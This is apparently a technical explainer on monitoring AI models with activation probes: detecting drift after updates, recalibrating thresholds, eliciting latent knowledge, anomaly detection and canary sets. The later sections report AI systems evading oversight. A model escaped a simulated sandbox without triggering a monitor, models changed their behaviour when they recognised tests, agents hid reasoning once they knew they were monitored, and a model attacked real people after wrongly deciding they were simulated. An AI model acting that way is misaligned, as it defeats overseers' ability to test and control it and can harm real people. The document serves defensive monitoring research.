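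Those extra alarms probably reflect real changes in the distribution of scores. The usual KS threshold assumes two independent samples, but the study scored the same prompts before and after the update, so its samples are paired. A prompt that scores high before the update tends to score high afterwards, which cancels much of the random variation. If an update changed nothing, D would be exactly zero. The usual threshold is therefore too high for paired scores, and when D exceeds it, the distribution has almost certainly changed. In these cases the change had little effect on the false-positive rate, as in the fifth row of the table of shifts.

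A test that accounts for the pairing of old and new scores would detect even more shifts that barely change the false-positive rate. *Testing for equal correlation matrices with application to paired gene expression data* (2018) explains that standard permutation tests are unsuitable for paired data, and instead swaps the two values within randomly chosen pairs. A probe owner could do the same with old and new scores. With 1,000 prompts and a correlation of 0.95 between the two sets of scores, a shift of 0.05 standard deviations is about five standard errors, compared with about one for independent samples. The paired test would almost always detect that shift, even though the shift raises the false-positive rate only from 1% to 1.1%.

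The recount and the estimated rate do better because they measure what the owner cares about. A recount relies on about ten prompts out of 1,000, so its standard error is about 32% of the rate. The estimated rate comes from fitting a normal curve to all 1,000 scores, which halves the standard error to about 16% if the scores are normal. In eight of the nine cells that start from a base model, the top 1% of benign scores began higher than a normal curve would predict. The two checks still performed about equally well, so the estimate's smaller random error seems to roughly offset its imperfect fit. Both need the same scores, so an owner may as well run both and look more closely when they disagree.

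Many of the estimated-rate check's mistakes were probably borderline cases. About two-thirds of its misses came from three Llama cells in which the rate at the main layer had risen by a factor of only 2.1 to 2.4. The check did worst on the Qwen2.5 update, where it caught one in three damaged layers on average.

ATC estimates an error rate from the number of low-confidence predictions. It caught fewer than half of the damaged cells, although it ranked cells by damage slightly better than the estimated rate did (AUROC 0.965 against 0.952). Its estimates probably moved in the right direction but not far enough to reach the cutoffs of 2 and 0.5, so cutoffs closer to 1 might work better. The estimates may have fallen short because ATC treats a benign prompt far above the threshold as a confident detection, not a likely mistake.

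The AUROC rule uses two of Duan's criteria and raises an alarm if the AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70. It flagged only two of the 156 layer cells, because a shift that moves benign and harmful scores together does not change their ranking.

The AUROC is still worth checking, since a new threshold can't fix a probe that no longer ranks harmful prompts above benign ones. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, refusal fine-tuning lowered the AUROC of standard probes by about 5 to 10 points. In Shire and Kim's own fine-tuned models, the median drop was under one point. The studies used different models, prompts and training data, and nobody has worked out which of these differences explains the gap.

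Comparing the activations directly can also miss a change in the false-positive rate. In the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the rate more than tripled even though a common similarity measure stayed at or above 0.993 (out of a maximum of 1) at every layer.

### Resetting the threshold

If the false-positive rate has changed, the simplest repair is to choose a new threshold that flags 1% of the stored benign prompts under the new model. This needs no new labels and does not change the probe's weights. Shire and Kim tried it in the nine cells that start from a base model. On other benign prompts, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The repair also worked when they replaced the linear probe with a small neural network.

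A single reset is less precise than those averages suggest. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for the number of benign examples needed:

n ≈ 4/(r²p)

Here p is the target false-positive rate and r is the acceptable relative error at 95% confidence. Measuring a 1% rate to within half of its value takes 1,600 benign prompts, and measuring it to within a tenth takes 40,000. With 1,000 prompts, the true rate after a reset could easily be from about 0.4% to 1.6%.

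Berlin, who works on AI security at Cisco, recalibrates the whole range of scores, instead of a single threshold, at each model release. The method uses benign examples to convert raw scores to a fixed scale, on which 0.3 always means a false-positive rate of 1% and 0.5 means 0.1%. A company can then block at one level and alert at another without changing either number after an update. Berlin tested the method on credit card fraud, using 59,706 legitimate transactions to set the scale. On another 139,315 legitimate transactions, the false-positive rate was 1.023% for a target of 1%, and 0.0093% for a target of 0.01%. The test used one fraud model and didn't update it, so it shows that the scale is accurate but not how accurate it remains across releases.

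Resetting the threshold restores the false-positive rate, but not necessarily the old detection rate. After the Mistral base-to-Instruct update and the reset, the share of harmful prompts the probe caught was down from 40% to 35% in one collection and from 71% to 63% in another. In the other seven cases, detection stayed close to its old level or above it. Detection can also drop when the reset takes effect, which may surprise an owner. In the first Mistral collection, it fell from 79% on the updated model before the reset to 35% after it, because the old threshold had been producing 15 times the intended false alarms.

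Whether resetting the threshold is enough depends on how the update changed the scores. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) compared two kinds of damage on artificial scores. A large uniform shift left the AUROC unchanged but cut accuracy from 73.5% to 55.0%, and a new threshold recovered 91% of the loss. When the signal became weaker relative to the noise, a new threshold recovered only 17% to 37% of the loss.

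Varshney recommends telling the two apart by fitting a line that predicts each prompt's new score from its old one. If the new scores lie close to a line with a slope of 1 but are all higher or all lower than before, the update has mainly shifted them. If they scatter widely around the line, the signal may have weakened. The owner already has the paired scores, so this takes almost no extra work.

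The owner should also rescore stored harmful prompts, whose old labels still apply, because scores on benign prompts don't measure how many harmful ones the probe now misses. With 100 harmful prompts, the standard error of the detection rate is about 5 percentage points. That is small enough to notice a fall from 74% to 37%, but noticing a fall from 40% to 35% would take several hundred prompts.

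The stored prompts must also resemble current traffic. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but the same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another collection. Shire and Kim cite concurrent work in which resetting a threshold on prompts from a different population left the false-positive rate off target. Anyone who controls the update or the stored data can defeat these checks, so the owner should limit who can change either.

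### Repairs that use live traffic

An owner without stored prompts might try to reset the probe's threshold using live traffic. Shire and Kim tested *quantile transfer*, which chooses the new threshold so that the probe flags the same share of traffic as before the update. When 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update, the false-positive rate was between 0.98 and 1.09 times its target.

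Quantile transfer fails when the share of harmful prompts changes, and it works worst during an attack, when that share rises. Suppose the probe receives 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful, and flags 40 of the harmful prompts and 99 of the benign ones. Quantile transfer keeps flagging 139 prompts in every 10,000. If the number of harmful prompts then rises to 500, the probe can catch at most 139 of them, or 28%, even if it makes no false alarms. In Shire and Kim's tests, raising the harmful share from 1% to 5% cut detection to between 21% and 23% on the collection they used most. When a quarter of the traffic was harmful, detection was 5% or less.

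*Restandardization* adjusts the probe's inputs instead of its threshold. Each probe in the study subtracted the average of every activation and divided by its standard deviation before applying its weights. These averages and standard deviations came from the training prompts, and restandardization recalculates them with the new model. Restandardizing on the original training prompts, half of them harmful, brought the false-positive rate to between 1.0 and 1.7 times its target. Restandardizing on live traffic with 1% harmful prompts produced a rate between 5 and 24 times the target, which was worse than doing nothing in eight of the nine cells.

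The difference comes from the mix of prompts. Suppose benign prompts score −1 on average and harmful ones +1, so the average of a balanced training set is 0. Live traffic is almost all benign, so its average is close to −1. Subtracting the live average instead of the training average raises every score by about 1, so many benign prompts cross the threshold.

Realignment, which maps the new activations back to the old ones, preserved the AUROC in these tests but often left the alarm rate wrong. The false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine base-model cells with the more flexible of two maps, and in six of them with a map limited to rotations and reflections. An owner who realigns a probe still has to recount its false alarms and will often need to reset the threshold.

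## Monitoring a concept that people cannot label

Refitting a probe, rescoring a canary set and auditing a random sample all require examples with known labels. People can read a prompt and decide whether it is harmful. But an owner may also want a probe for "the model believes this statement" or "this plan is safe", and people may be unable to supply those labels. Fraud detection systems can get labels later from chargebacks, but there is no equivalent record of what a model believed. A plan with thousands of steps may be too complicated to check, and carrying it out to see what happens could cause the harm the monitor is meant to prevent.

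The problem grows as models become more capable, partly because people often judge what a model is doing from the reasoning it writes down. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives some of the figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models were limited to problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

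In another AISI test, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can do, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The tested model was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try.

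As the reversed rule showed, no detector can catch every harmful change without labels. Any substitute for labels therefore adds an assumption, and the substitute is of little use if that assumption fails whenever the probe fails.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

The best-known statement of the problem is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. Its example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. An AI predicts what the security camera would show after each of many possible plans, then carries out a plan whose predicted video people would rate highly. Some plans swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, but the video still looks fine. To predict that video correctly, the model must have represented the tampering somewhere in its computation. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting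 the model to report such facts.

The obvious method is to train a *reporter*, an extra output that reads the model's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" A probe is a very simple reporter. People can label only the easy cases, so the owner trains on those and hopes that the reporter also answers correctly on the hard ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training can't tell apart:

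- The *direct translator* converts the model's own representation of the situation into human terms. It reports tampering even if nobody could see it on the video.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the plan. It reports that the diamond is safe whenever a person would think so.

The human simulator and the direct translator give identical answers on every case that people label correctly, so they have the same training error on those cases and the same score on a canary set of such cases. If people mislabel 2% of the training cases, the human simulator copies the mistakes and appears 100% accurate, while the direct translator appears 98% accurate. More labels from the same people would not correct this.

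Adding cameras would help for a while. Christiano and colleagues think many independent sensors are sensible, but they expect that a capable enough system could find plans that fool all of them. Their argument shows only that training on easy cases can fail. They write that it isn't obvious which reporter training would find, and they consider it plausible that translating is the more natural solution. ARC looks for methods that work even in the worst case, which is a stricter standard than most owners of a monitor need. The announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, which for a probe is the concept mapping.

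### Labels from a stronger model

An owner who can't label cases might ask a more capable model to label them. This is cheap and works where the stronger model is reliable, but the probe's accuracy score then measures how often the probe agrees with the stronger model.

Suppose a stronger model labels 1,000 yes/no cases and gets 100 wrong, and a probe trained on such labels agrees with 950 of them, so it looks 95% accurate. Its true accuracy could be anywhere from 85%, if it copied all 100 mistakes and added 50 of its own, to 95%, if it was right in all 50 disagreements. Now suppose the cases become harder and the stronger model gets 300 wrong. The probe may still agree with 950 labels, in which case the owner would measure the same 95% even though the true accuracy had fallen to between 65% and 75%.

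There is good reason to expect shared mistakes. Campos and colleagues cite findings that language models judging code favor their own programs, react to superficial edits such as renamed variables, and rarely improve their answers by checking their own work. A labeller that learned from human ratings may also have become a human simulator, in which case its labels contain the errors the owner hoped to avoid.

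Labels from a stronger model are unsuitable for some concepts. For example, the stronger model may correctly label whether a statement is true, but not whether the monitored model believes it. The developer of the most capable model also has no stronger model to provide labels.

### Agreement among probes

Another option is to train several probes on different data and treat disagreement between them as a warning. If two probes are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong only 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, both are wrong 9.1% of the time, so disagreement would reveal only 9% of the first probe's mistakes.

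*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) provides the nearest evidence on how independent such readings are. It compared how well several activation-based detectors worked across many tasks and layers. The results of two detectors that scored the same activations in different ways correlated at 0.97. Using a sparse autoencoder's features instead of raw activations made little difference, with a correlation of 0.99. The detectors therefore tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, though these correlations don't show whether they made the same mistakes on individual inputs. Even so, it would be unwise to treat agreement between such detectors as independent confirmation.

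Another detector used a different kind of measurement, estimating how much the model's answer would change if parts of its activations were replaced. Its results were more independent, correlating at only 0.60 with those of the activation detector. But simply combining the two kinds of measurement didn't improve detection.

Training probes on different subjects doesn't solve the problem either. Probes trained on geography, chemistry and history have all learned from questions that people can answer. If each has learned what a well-informed person would say, they will agree even on a question that such a person would get wrong.

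### Disagreement between a probe and the model's output

A probe can also check a model's answer. *Legible Failures* tested this with a simple memory task. Each prompt paired eight nouns with eight action words, added 64 random tokens as a distraction, and then asked which action went with one of the nouns. In the 14 models that made enough mistakes to measure, a probe on the model's activations found the right action in about 32% of the cases that the model got wrong, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight actions.

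The monitor gives each answer a score:

score = probe's confidence × (+1 if the probe and the model agree, −1 if they disagree)

A probe that is 90% confident gives a score of 0.9 if the model's answer matches the probe's and −0.9 if it doesn't. Across 16 models, this score separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's own confidence did, by an average of 0.079 in AUROC. The probe's confidence without the sign was no better than the model's. Predictive entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers, did nearly as well as the signed score, with a difference of 0.025 and a confidence interval that included zero. An owner should try entropy first, since it needs no probe.

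The experiment trained the probe on known correct answers, which an owner monitoring a model's beliefs may not have. Comparing the probe with the model also misses cases where both are wrong. In the chakras conversation that reversed the "factuality" direction, the model's own answers on the topic also became wrong, so the probe and the model would mostly have agreed. STUDD has the same weakness when its student copies an outdated rule.

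### Tasks with checkable answers

A computer can check the answers to some tasks, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether a formal proof is valid. A model's owner could train a probe for "this work is correct" on such tasks, measure its accuracy there, and then use it on plans that nobody can check.

Campos and colleagues tested a milder version of this on the two sets of programming tasks where their verdict probes had failed. Predictors of whether the program itself was correct transferred better, but largely because they detected problems that the model tends to fail. They were much worse at distinguishing correct from incorrect programs written for the same problem.

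An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a model writes ten programs for an easy problem and ten for a hard one, and nine of the easy problem's programs are correct but only one of the hard problem's is. A predictor scores every program for the easy problem 1 and every program for the hard problem 0. Its AUROC over all 20 programs is 0.90, although it has no information about any individual program. Within each problem, its AUROC is 0.5. An owner who must choose the safe plan from ten plans for the same task needs the within-problem AUROC.

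The larger worry is that tasks are often checkable because people understand them well. These are the easy cases of the ELK problem, so a probe that does well on them could still be a human simulator. One partial test is to train the probe only on the easiest checkable tasks and evaluate it on the hardest ones. If it fails on those, there is little reason to trust it on tasks that people cannot check.

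### Changing the direction and watching behavior

A causal experiment tests whether the model uses the pattern that a probe reads. The experimenter changes the activations along the probe's direction, lets the rest of the computation continue, and observes what the model does. If the model's behavior doesn't change, the direction may only be correlated with the concept.

*Legible Failures* ran such a test on its memory task:

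1. Record the average activations for each possible answer, using training examples.
2. When the probe and the model disagree, compute the direction from the average for the model's answer to the average for the probe's answer.
3. Move the activations along that direction by half their length, and run the remaining layers.
4. Compare the result with a move of the same length in a random direction.

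This raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by 17 percentage points on average. Random directions fixed 2% to 18% of the wrong answers, so the choice of direction mattered. But the change also made 3% to 36% of the correct answers incorrect, because the probe was sometimes wrong.

The researchers also moved the activations toward the true answer, which showed how much the method could achieve with a perfect probe. This change fixed every wrong answer in some models but only 18% in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. A causal test may therefore fail because the experimenter changed the activations in the wrong place, even if the probe read them correctly.

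A successful test can mislead too. Campos and colleagues note that an artificial change can affect the output through pathways that the model doesn't normally use. A direction can also perfectly control a model's verdict on a program even when that verdict is wrong. If a direction represents "the answer that fits this conversation", moving along it would change the model's answers just as moving along a truth direction would.

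Causal tests also need behavior that someone can judge. The memory task met this need because the right word was known. But if changing a "this plan is safe" direction makes a model propose a different plan, someone still has to decide which plan is safe.

### Flagging inputs that the model processes unusually

*Anomaly detection* needs only a collection of cases that people trust. It checks whether a model is processing one input unusually, while drift detection checks whether a whole population of inputs has changed. Either can miss what the other finds. One very strange input among 1,000 changes the KS test's D by at most 0.001. If every score instead rises by 0.3 standard deviations, D is about 0.12, twice the threshold for samples of 1,000. But a detector that flags scores more than three standard deviations above average would go from about one alarm per 1,000 inputs to three or four,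 which is easy to overlook.

A common measure of how unusual an input is, the *Mahalanobis distance*, uses the mean μ and covariance Σ of the activations on trusted inputs:

distance = √( (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ) )

The Mahalanobis distance measures how many standard deviations an input's activations are from the mean, accounting for how much activations normally vary in each direction. Suppose two independent activations have a mean of zero and standard deviations of 2 and 0.1. An input at (3, 0) has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.5, which is ordinary. An input at (0, 0.5) is closer to the mean in Euclidean distance, but its Mahalanobis distance is 5. DriftLens also uses the mean and covariance, but to compare whole windows of inputs.

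*Mechanistic anomaly detection*, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, applies this idea to the ELK problem. In the trusted cases, the SmartVault model predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond is there. If it later predicts the same picture because someone has tampered with the camera, its internal computation should differ. The detector could flag that case even if nobody had anticipated tampering.

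Johnston and colleagues tested detectors on "quirky" models, which they fine-tuned to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names like "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule that is sometimes right when it contained one of 16 names like "Bob". The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. They then had to separate Alice-like from Bob-like prompts among hard questions with names they had not seen. An earlier version of the data used only one name of each kind, which made the task easier because a detector could flag any prompt without "Alice".

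The table gives the average AUROC across detectors on five tasks, with the best result in brackets.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
| Multiplication | 0.89 (1.00) | 0.92 (1.00) |
| Squaring | 0.96 (0.98) | 0.97 (1.00) |
| City populations | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |

The detectors worked well on arithmetic, but no detector worked on every task and model. On the population and sentiment tasks, Llama had learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name, so the detectors' low scores there are real misses. On three other tasks it never learned the faulty rule, so there was nothing to detect. The best results are also hard to obtain in practice, because an owner needs labelled anomalies to choose the best detector and layer.

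Across all tasks, one of the better detectors had an average AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. If the scores for normal and anomalous inputs followed bell curves with equal spread, a threshold that flags 1% of normal inputs would catch about 19% of the anomalies on Mistral and 9% on Llama. At that threshold, a service with 100,000 normal requests a day would get 1,000 daily false alarms. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better tests.

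An unusual computation can still give the right answer. On Mistral, the detectors generally flagged Bob-like prompts about as well when the faulty rule happened to give the right answer as when it gave the wrong one. A two-sample test can similarly raise an alarm over harmless drift.

Drift can also make an anomaly detector less reliable. In the population task, the right answer was "true" for all the easy questions from Alice-like characters and for none of the hard ones, because of how the researchers happened to divide the data. A threshold set on the easy questions might flag nearly every hard one, even if the AUROC on the hard questions were high. An owner should therefore monitor the anomaly scores for drift and recount the false alarms when the scores shift.

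### Canary sets that a model can recognize as tests

If real cases have no labels, an owner can stage cases. For example, the owner might set up tasks in which a model has an opportunity to deceive someone, record what it does, and store the results as a canary set. This gives known answers only for invented situations, and capable models often detect that a situation is staged.

According to 凤凰网, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one AISI pre-deployment test. A model can consider this without concluding that it is being tested or changing its behavior, but there is evidence that awareness of evaluation does affect behavior. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025),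 which summarizes findings presented by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, reports that removing this awareness made covert harmful behavior more common and adding it had the opposite effect. OpenAI has also found that its agents write much less of their reasoning once they learn that a monitor is present.

How much this matters depends on the concept. A request for help with a cyberattack is harmful even if the model thinks it is a test, so the stored label remains correct, although the activations might differ from those in real use. The problem is bigger for a probe that predicts what the model will do, because the model may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. The owner would collect too few examples of bad behavior, and those might not resemble the bad behavior that occurs when the model thinks nobody is testing it.

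Suppose an owner stages 100 unsafe plans, and the model suspects a test in 96 of them. A probe catches 90 of the 100, but only four of the plans test it when the model suspects nothing. Even if the probe caught all four, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate in such cases would run from 40% to 100%. Reaching Gao's minimum of 59 harmless tasks doesn't help either if the model treats staged tasks differently from real ones.

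An owner could try to measure test recognition inside the model and discard the canaries that trigger it. Anthropic has a method of this kind, in which an investigator with interpretability tools reviews a transcript and a judge then scores how strongly the internal readouts connect awareness of a test to something the model chose to do. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored high enough to show such a connection, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. The readouts are also meant to solve a labeling problem that applies to them too, since people can't label with certainty whether a model thinks it is being tested.

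More realistic canaries are worth having, but a model can also mistake reality for a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The paper recommends treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. For the same reason, an owner shouldn't discard a canary that caught the model misbehaving just because the model suspected a test.

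A classifier two-sample test on the activations of canaries and live cases can at least show whether a canary set resembles real use. If the classifier does no better than guessing, that is some evidence of a resemblance, though the test may miss real differences when the set is small. If the classifier separates them easily, the owner should replace the canaries that are easiest to tell apart with replays of past live cases, including the full preceding conversation. The replays will often lack labels, but they can show whether the probe's scores on staged canaries fall within the range of its scores on real cases.
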